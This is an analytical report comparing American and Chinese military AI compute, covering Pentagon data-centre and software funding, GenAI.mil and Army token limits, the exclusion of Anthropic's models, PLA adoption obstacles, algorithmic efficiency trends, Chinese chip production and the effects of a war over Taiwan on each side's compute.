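An Army official named Anderson said in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that storage and compute hardly constrain AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

Stanley proposes that the military have its own compute, in a programme called the AI Arsenal. National centres of more than 100 megawatts would train models on classified data, regional centres of more than 10 megawatts would adapt them, and movable units of up to one megawatt would go to the front. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. A 100-megawatt centre could therefore run about 70,000 H100s, far more than Maven's language models needed on their busiest day. A one-megawatt unit could run about 700.

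### Money for data centres and money for software

DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and supporting infrastructure. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". The $46 billion is mandatory funding, which comes outside the annual spending bills, and is part of the $350 billion mandatory request set out in the department's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

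The administration had counted on a special budget bill for roughly that amount, but by the summer leading Republican appropriators were doubtful, according to *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, War on the Rocks, 2026). A vote in Congress could therefore leave the US military without its own data centres, even though the US has the most chips.

Lackey's main concern is software. Commands usually pay for AI software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also cover training, repairs and fuel, and the Iran war drained those accounts. In June the White House asked Congress for another $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defence, but the request had no dedicated line for the AI software that presidential directives had ordered that month. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells military planning software, and he acknowledges the company's interest,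 but his account of where the money comes from doesn't depend on it. That funding arrangement means the Pentagon could buy the chips and then lack the money for software to run on them.

An Army War College publication, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, describes a smaller case in which Army users found problems with an AI tool called Donovan. The programme that paid for its licences couldn't pay for further development, so the tool did not improve.

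### GenAI.mil and the Army's token limits

GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users in May, according to Stanley, and almost 1.7 million at the start of July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The July figure is nearly half of the department's 3.5 million personnel. Edwards adds that users had built more than 100,000 custom agents.

User counts don't measure how much work the service does. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. GenAI.mil couldn't connect to the official's inbox or to other programs, and the official couldn't build agents on it. That last point seems to contradict the figure of 100,000 agents. Perhaps the official meant agents that act inside other software, or had fewer permissions than other users. Either way, the official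 was complaining about what the software could connect to, and more chips wouldn't change that.

The Army also buys AI through Ask Sage, a platform that offers models from OpenAI, Google and Meta for sensitive but unclassified work such as personnel management and purchasing. Each user got at least 200,000 tokens a month and automatically received more after running out. People who used few tokens got reminders to use more. In May the Army's chief information officer announced unlimited tokens. By mid-June the shared pool was empty and the limits were back, according to an internal email to the Army's research and development command that *Wired* obtained in July. In the email, quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*, officials said they were unsure whether the Army would renew the pool after 1 October.

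International Business Times UK's *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool* presents the episode as demand exceeding infrastructure. But the email it quotes mentions tokens, not chips, and the size of the pool suggests that the limit was money. The pool reportedly held 100 million tokens, which one of DeepSeek's chips could process in less than six hours. That figure may be wrong or cover only part of the Army's purchase, since 500 people using their minimum allowance would empty such a pool in a month. Even a pool a thousand times as large would take one eight-chip server only about a month to process.

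The Army had bought a fixed number of tokens and used them up. Its contract with Ask Sage has a ceiling of $49 million over five years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, or under $10 million a year for a force of about a million soldiers. John Mark Suhy, technology chief at the contractor Greystones Group, blames the lack of rules for dividing the tokens. He argues in an opinion article that the Pentagon should decide who gets priority before it buys more (Suhy 2026).

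Such a rule would matter in a war because, without it, a clerk rewriting job descriptions draws on the same pool as an engineer working on a weapon. But the reports are about unclassified work and don't show that the limits affected anyone fighting in Iran.

### The exclusion of Anthropic's models

The Pentagon also lost access to a leading model while chips were plentiful. Anthropic's Claude was the first large language model on the military's classified networks, and in March 2026 it was still the only one in operation there, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in March it ordered staff to remove the company's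 technology from military operations within six months.

The dispute didn't stop the fighting, but replacing one model with others required months of work. The *Washington Post* reported in March that American planners were using Claude with Maven against Iran, according to Turkey's Anadolu Agency. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90 percent of the move was complete and that Maven had switched months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

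In October, Toh and Mullins were less convinced that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cite reports of difficulty removing Claude, but those reports date from March and so don't directly contradict Michael. Michael did have a strong incentive to describe the change as a success, since he expected a federal appeals court in Washington to rule on the designation that autumn.

In late November an Anthropic model had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index. If the exclusion still held then, American forces couldn't use the best American model, and a Chinese model only had to match the best one the Pentagon could use. The loss was limited because OpenAI, Google and xAI also had strong models, and a country with only one leading developer would have lost much more.

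### Whether faster adoption can replace compute

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks the advantage will go to whichever country fields AI fastest. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built a nuclear bomb, because governments can deny one another enriched uranium. AI is harder to restrict, since researchers publish their methods, developers release model weights, and companies sell the chips around the world. Dotterrer estimates that open-weight models are about three months behind the leading models, so he thinks American discoveries can't provide a lasting lead. In his view, the scarce resources are compute where the forces are, people who can adapt a general model to a military task, and organisations that move quickly.

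Dotterrer cites a count in which the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. Those figures are old, and his own argument makes researchers less important. His evidence about the Army is better. The Army sends officers to study machine learning, then promotes them less often than other officers because the programme takes up the years when they would hold the posts that lead to promotion. The military also competes for engineers with companies that pay six- and seven-figure salaries.

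The spread of ideas does not shrink the compute gap, though. Dotterrer says the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. If ideas spread within months, American forces get the same improvement as China's, and the country with ten times the chips can still run ten times as much AI. A little over two years of that progress would cancel a tenfold gap if only China benefited.

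Fielding new models sooner can make up for having less compute per task. On AI Security Institute cyber tests, using ten times the compute per task improved results about as much as using models nine to ten months newer. If two armies got equally good new models on the same day, and one fielded them after one month and the other after six, the slower army would need roughly three times the compute per task to keep up during the five months in between. That estimate comes from cyber tests and doesn't account for how many tasks each army can run at once.

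The need for compute grows as more people use the systems. Breaking Defense says a heavy user, such as a programmer, can use 250,000 tokens a day. If all 1.7 million GenAI.mil users did so, they would need about 1,000 chips, assuming each chip processed tokens as fast as those running DeepSeek's service. If each user had an agent working constantly, they would need about 30,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The American stock could easily supply that many, but someone would have to buy the chips for the military and install them on the right networks. The PLA would need a much larger share of China's chips to do the same.

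So adoption and compute each make the other more valuable. An army that uses a tenth of its chips' capacity gains most from training its staff and connecting its data, while one that already uses all of it gains most from buying more chips. Dotterrer's ranking fits the first case, which probably describes both the American and the Chinese armed forces today.

### What holds back the PLA

Chinese defence experts have described similar problems in their own armed forces. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of their journal articles. The experts worried about the PLA's ability to gather and manage data, the quality of its sensors, its methods for testing AI systems, and whether commanders could trust the results. The review came out before DeepSeek's best-known models, so it is good evidence of what worried Chinese experts at the start of the decade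 but weaker evidence about the PLA now.

Target-recognition models learn from labelled examples, which are hard to get. To recognise American destroyers, a model needs pictures of them in bad weather, at odd angles and behind smoke or decoys. Peacetime photographs show little of this, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. American forces collected data throughout the Iran war, and Stanley told Congress that no private company can supply operational data at scale.

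That American advantage would be smaller in a war with China, because Iranian missile launchers don't look like Chinese warships. The planned regional data centres are meant partly to adapt models to the equipment American forces would face in the Pacific.

The Pentagon's records are also far from ready for AI. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles about 13 billion transactions, was still working in October to create a single authoritative source for its data. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy and deliver, so an early forecast of a shortage would be valuable, but no model can make a reliable one while the records disagree.

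Better models have reduced the PLA's need for military training data in some tasks. A general language model can translate an intercepted broadcast or summarise a report without such data, because it learned both skills from public text. General models help much less with sonar, since hardly any recordings of American submarines are public. The PLA has issued tenders for both kinds of system.

Testing is difficult for the same reason that data is. An engineer can check a ship detector against photographs it hasn't seen, but a system that recommends battle plans needs a realistic opponent, and exercises are only a partial substitute. An army that skips these tests gets new models sooner but learns about their faults in combat. Dotterrer counts each week of testing as a week in which rivals catch up, but that is true only if the model works, and the Army found in trials that Donovan didn't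 work well enough.

Trust in AI depends on the officers using it as well as the software. For about a decade, Chinese military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle the unexpected. AI might help such officers more than good ones, since it can propose a plan when they have none, but an officer who can't judge a situation also can't tell when the plan is wrong.

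Purges may make officers more cautious. In October 2025 the Chinese defence ministry announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the PLA. An officer who fears blame might reject an AI system's advice, or might follow it to have something to blame. Neither habit is good, and nobody outside China has measured which is more common.

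### Whether military-civil fusion speeds adoption

Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military work. Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, whom Dotterrer cites, sees the rivalry over military AI as a contest in adoption more than in technology. On this view, China's institutions let commercial techniques move quickly into procurement, then into follow-on contracts and military doctrine.

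Stanley told Congress nearly the opposite. He said American forces "excel at adoption and fielding" and that their adversaries' only winning strategy was to control the means of producing AI. Dotterrer wants the Army to reform, and Stanley was asking for money to build data centres, so each has reason to stress the danger that supports his case. Neither gives a measurement that covers both countries.

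The tenders give the policy some support. A PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek model in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, and deadlines for AI projects were often only three to six months away. But tenders are only requests, and no public record shows how many Chinese soldiers use the finished systems. The average contract that Nvidia's partners won from military-linked buyers was worth about $250,000, which is enough for a prototype but not for a system that combines data from several services.

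Maven shows how long that larger job can take. By Stanley's count, the system had over 50,000 users in May 2026, nine years after the project began, in a department of 3.5 million. Responsibility for it has moved between Pentagon offices several times, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Pentagon has since copied some of what Vaughn admires. Stanley says his office can now award certain contracts in as little as 45 days, down from years.

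Fusion has a clearer advantage when a supplier objects. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Anthropic held to its conditions in 2026. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the PLA in public. But the state's involvement also causes problems. Officials press developers to use Chinese chips that are harder to program, and some private bidders falsify their documents. Fusion probably helps the PLA start projects, but there is no good evidence yet that it gets working systems to more units than the American approach.

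### When these limits bind before compute does

In peacetime, and while people ask most of the questions, access, data, money and training limit military use of AI in both countries. The known military computing loads are tiny compared with either country's stock of chips. Even at Maven's wartime peak, its language models needed perhaps a few thousand chips, and China could spare that many.

Close to the front, the network or the local hardware limits the use of AI, however much compute the country has in total. A ship that has lost its link to a data centre cannot use the chips there. *The Pentagon’s IT agency wants to bridge network gaps in the Pacific* (Williams, 2026) quotes the deputy commander of American forces in the region saying that the old ways of connecting with partners "are simply no longer sufficient". At home, the general in charge of defending the Pentagon's networks said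 that decades of delayed maintenance had put them in "potential peril" for the AI age (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*).

In a sudden crisis, a military can run short of compute even if its country has plenty, because in the first weeks it can use only the chips already on secure networks. The United States faces this form of the problem. The Pentagon could reduce the shortage by paying for reserve capacity in advance, which its AI Arsenal would do if Congress funds it.

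Compute becomes the main limit once agents work with little supervision. The PLA would reach that limit much sooner than American forces, because ten agents for each service member would use about half of China's chips but only a few percent of America's. Until then, better data, testing and training would help the PLA more than extra chips, and each improvement would bring it closer to the level of use at which export controls begin to constrain it.

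## How long a compute advantage lasts, in peace and in a war over Taiwan

If the PLA ran short of chips, the shortage could ease with time. Researchers keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute, and Chinese factories are making more chips. But the American advantage could also grow, because having more compute may let the US develop better models than China's. A war over Taiwan would change the outlook for both countries, since almost all the best AI chips are made there.

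### How quickly a fixed task gets cheaper

Most estimates measure how much less compute developers need each year to train a model to the same level of ability. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the yearly fall at two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability and estimated a yearly fall of about sixfold, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. Anson Ho later raised his best guess to tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its higher estimate only on the models that reached each level with the least compute so far.

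The estimates differ so much because few developers publish how much compute they use, and a few data points can mislead. In Ho's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall implausibly fast, by more than 200-million-fold in a year. Ho also suspects that better data, including data generated by stronger models, explains much of the fall. Only a country that follows a leader can reduce its compute by using data from stronger models.

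If China already has equally capable models, the cost of running them matters more than the cost of training them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Part of the fall came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which would not help a country that can't get the chips. The paper attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better models and software.

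These rates can be converted into time:

*years to catch up = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)*

The table shows how long China would need to do a task that the United States can already do with its larger stock of chips, assuming China's own stock stays the same.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 6-to-1 gap | 10-to-1 gap | 12-to-1 gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 31 months | 40 months | 43 months |
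| Threefold | 20 months | 25 months | 27 months |
| Sixfold | 12 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| Tenfold | 9 months | 12 months | 13 months |

A country with a tenth of its rival's compute therefore trails by about two years if the compute needed for a given task falls threefold each year, and by one year if it falls tenfold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitoring a country's networks takes 500,000 chips today, and that the United States can spare that many but China only 50,000. After two years of threefold falls, the job takes about 56,000 chips, and China can do it about a month later. If China's chip stock also grew by half each year, roughly its pace in 2026, the wait would be about 18 months.

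### Why catching up on one task doesn't close the gap

This calculation works only for a task with a ceiling, beyond which extra compute adds nothing useful. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain what happens with and without one. In their model, a developer's performance depends on how much it invests in training:

*performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))*

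Money buys more computation as chips get cheaper, and the same computation produces better performance as algorithms improve. Either kind of progress has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment buys a better model, which helps the largest investors too.

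Suppose performance rises by one point whenever a developer's effective compute grows tenfold, and better algorithms triple everyone's effective compute each year. A leader with ten times its rival's compute starts at one point, and the rival starts at zero. After 2.1 years the rival reaches one point, but the leader has reached two. From then on, the rival always has the abilities the leader had 2.1 years earlier. If performance above one point isn't useful, however, the rival has caught up completely after 2.1 years.

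Recognising a ship in a clear satellite image and translating a fixed number of intercepted broadcasts both have a ceiling of this kind. Simulating a hypersonic missile has no clear ceiling. In cyber operations, the compute needed rises whenever the enemy improves its defences. Pilz and colleagues add that in zero-sum contests, where one side gains only by beating the other, a small advantage can bring outsized rewards.

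Their model concerns training, but they also note that a developer whose models are near a performance ceiling can use a larger stock of chips to run more copies, or faster ones, for defence. The United States could do this even if Chinese models were equally capable. Older abilities get cheaper to use, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

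While the gap in chips lasts, the United States could get each ability that needs a lot of compute a year or two before China. The value of this lead depends on how fast American forces field those abilities. If they took a year longer than the PLA to put each new system into service, they would lose about half of a two-year lead.

### Whether more compute would end model parity

A country with more chips can also test more ideas for improving models and run more AI systems that do research. If this made American models improve faster, the United States would have better models and more of them running.

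*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) examines whether AI research could speed itself up in this way. Its model divides research into many tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. AI progress can raise the share of tasks that AI can do (capability) or the amount of research that each chip does (efficiency). Progress keeps accelerating on its own only if both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which in the model means a score above 1 for each. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error, and progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations.

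Tadepalli's model has a single fixed stock of compute and doesn't compare countries, but his formula for research output allows a rough comparison. With his central estimate of how easily one research task can replace another, it is approximately:

*R = (a¹·⁶⁴ × X⁻⁰·⁶⁴ + (1 − a)¹·⁶⁴ × L⁻⁰·⁶⁴)⁻¹·⁵⁶*

Here *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do, *L* is the number of human researchers and *X* is the number of researchers whose work the chips can do. When *a* is larger than *X*/(*L* + *X*), the chips' share of the combined workforce, output is *L* + *X*. Suppose each country has 1,000 human researchers, Chinese chips can do the work of another 1,000, and American chips can do the work of 10,000. If AI can do a tenth of the tasks, American research output is only about 3 percent higher than China's. If it can do half, American output is about twice as high, and at nine tenths it is five and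 a half times as high. American models would not improve five and a half times as fast, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

An advantage in compute therefore affects research most once AI does most of the work. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that developers use for training and experiments, which already matter. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. Ho quotes a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho thinks this makes runaway progress less likely. The need to test ideas at large scale also makes a large stock of chips more valuable, because a developer without one can't tell which ideas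 will work at full size.

A larger training run may also gain more from the same published idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continued, Chinese developers would gain less from American discoveries than American developers do. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds at about 2 × 10²⁵, the size of the largest Chinese runs.

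Compute may not decide who has the best models. Ho notes that models improved a great deal in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. China has also stayed within about seven months of the United States on average while using far less compute. Because Chinese developers can learn from American results, American researchers have to keep making new discoveries to hold the same lead. More compute probably gives the United States some advantage in models, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain, and it would grow if AI took over most research.

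### What Chinese factories could produce by 2029

China would shorten all these delays if it made many more good chips. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that shipments of high-end AI chips in China will reach 5 million in 2026, up 83 percent from 2025. That is close to the 5.9 million chips Nvidia will make for the whole world. But the forecast probably includes Nvidia's sales in China, which another research firm put at 678,000 chips in the first half of the year, compared with 572,000 for Huawei. The average Huawei chip is also about a seventh as powerful as the average Nvidia chip.

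The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. This forecast of market share doesn't show how many chips China will make, because the share would reach 100 percent if imports stopped, however few chips China made.

Huawei plans to have its Ascend 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than it first intended, and to upgrade its chips every year through 2029 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). Earlier in 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) pointed out that Huawei expected its chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's. The new schedule may change that, but an earlier launch does not show how many chips Huawei can make.

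The number of AI chips China can make depends largely on SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, and on Chinese memory companies. SMIC is expanding slowly and can't make the most advanced chips, partly because it has trouble buying the best tools. The most important is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits. Both SMIC and the memory company CXMT have to work without it.

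CXMT is no longer short of money. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that it made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. Morgan Stanley expects it to process 500,000 silicon wafers a month by 2028, about 15 percent of the world's capacity for ordinary working memory, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

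High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to make, and no Chinese company yet produces it in volume. CXMT reportedly has HBM3E, the version after HBM3, in trial production. If CXMT raised the usable share of its HBM3 from one fifth to three fifths, the same factories could supply enough for about 720,000 Huawei chips a year instead of 240,000, provided SMIC made enough processors. China's output could therefore rise faster than its factory construction suggests. Still, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal calls the remaining gap with foreign memory makers "hard to close".

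Even with very fast growth, China would need years to narrow the gap in total compute. If the American stock doubled every year from about 32 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, China's stock would have to triple every year from about 3.2 million to cut the American lead from ten to one to about three to one by the end of 2029. In 2027 alone, China would have to add 6.4 million H100-equivalents, about seven times Huawei's output in 2026. The American stock may more than double each year, since world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

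### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics argue that export controls push China to make its own chips. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, told AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times that the new restrictions were "a huge boost" for the switch to domestic chips, but called their short-term effect a "total lockdown". Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, expects the switch to become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

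Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls will largely fail if the United States relies on them alone, because smugglers evade them and developers such as DeepSeek adapt by using chips more efficiently. It also cites Huawei's Mate60 Pro, a phone that appeared in 2023 despite American controls on 5G technology.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the controls began. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points out that Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and prioritized chips in its Made in China 2025 plan, while the American controls took shape only after 2019. Bresnick argues that relaxing the controls now wouldn't change Beijing's plans, because China knows that Washington could cut off its chips at any time. In his view, strict controls add little to China's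 drive for self-sufficiency and give the Pentagon more time.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, because controls on finished chips probably speed up the adoption of Chinese ones, while controls on tools and memory slow their production. Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls, but Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia's products for training. Now that they can't buy enough Nvidia chips, Huawei gains customers, revenue and programmers who help fix its software. But more customers alone can't raise output if SMIC lacks tools and most of CXMT's HBM doesn't work. Beijing has also kept out Nvidia's H200 chips to help domestic makers, so some of the switch to Chinese chips would have happened without the controls.

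Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a compromise. The United States would sell China only chips about as good as those China already makes in quantity, and would limit the number to keep a lead in total compute of about eight or nine to one. Huawei would face more competition at home, but only if Beijing let Chinese companies buy the American chips.

### What a war over Taiwan would do to each side's compute

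TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. It began production in the United States in 2025, but Stanford HAI still describes the world's supply as dependent on one company in Taiwan. An invasion or blockade of Taiwan would probably stop most of that supply, including most new AI chips for the United States.

If a war shut TSMC's factories, China would lose less than the United States, because American rules already keep it from buying the best chips made in Taiwan. SMIC could keep making Huawei's processors as long as it had the tools, spare parts and materials, so new supply would favour China. The controls may therefore reduce what Beijing has to lose from such a war, though AI chips would be only one of many considerations.

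The existing stock of chips favours the United States and would matter more at first. Suppose a war began at the end of 2026 and stopped all new American supply. If a tenth of each country's chips failed every year (an invented figure) and Huawei kept up its 2026 output, the American lead would shrink from ten to one to about five to one after three years. If Huawei tripled its output, the lead would fall to about 2.5 to one. In a war lasting months, the ratio would hardly change. Both countries could also get more work from the same chips each year by improving their software.

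China's reliance on chips rented abroad would also give the United States an advantage, because Washington could press data-centre owners to cut off Chinese customers. China could lose perhaps a quarter of the compute it uses. This would mostly affect companies and AI developers, because the PLA is unlikely to put its secrets on machines in foreign countries. Beijing could replace some of the lost compute by taking the H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

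Electricity supply would favour China slightly. AI data centres around the world could draw 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. The United States has far more chips, so widespread damage to its grid would idle far more compute than similar damage in China would. But FDD notes that Chinese companies need more chips and more power to do the same work. Either government could supply military sites first, which need only a small share of the total.

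China would have to disable many data centres to remove the American lead in compute. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country. Colossus 2, the largest AI site, holds about 4 percent of American AI compute. To cut a ten-to-one lead to five to one, China would have to disable the equivalent of 13 such sites. Their distance from Taiwan also favours the United States. China's Horinger site holds about 2.5 percent of Chinese compute, so losing it wouldn't greatly reduce China's capacity either. A missile strike on either country's territory would risk nuclear escalation, which makes cyberattacks and sabotage more likely.

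China would have the advantage close to the fighting. Its forces would operate near their own data centres and could connect to them by land cable. American ships and aircraft would depend on long satellite and undersea links, which China could jam or cut. The regional data centres that the Pentagon wants to build would shorten those links, but any centre close enough to help much in a war over Taiwan would also be easier for Chinese missiles to reach.
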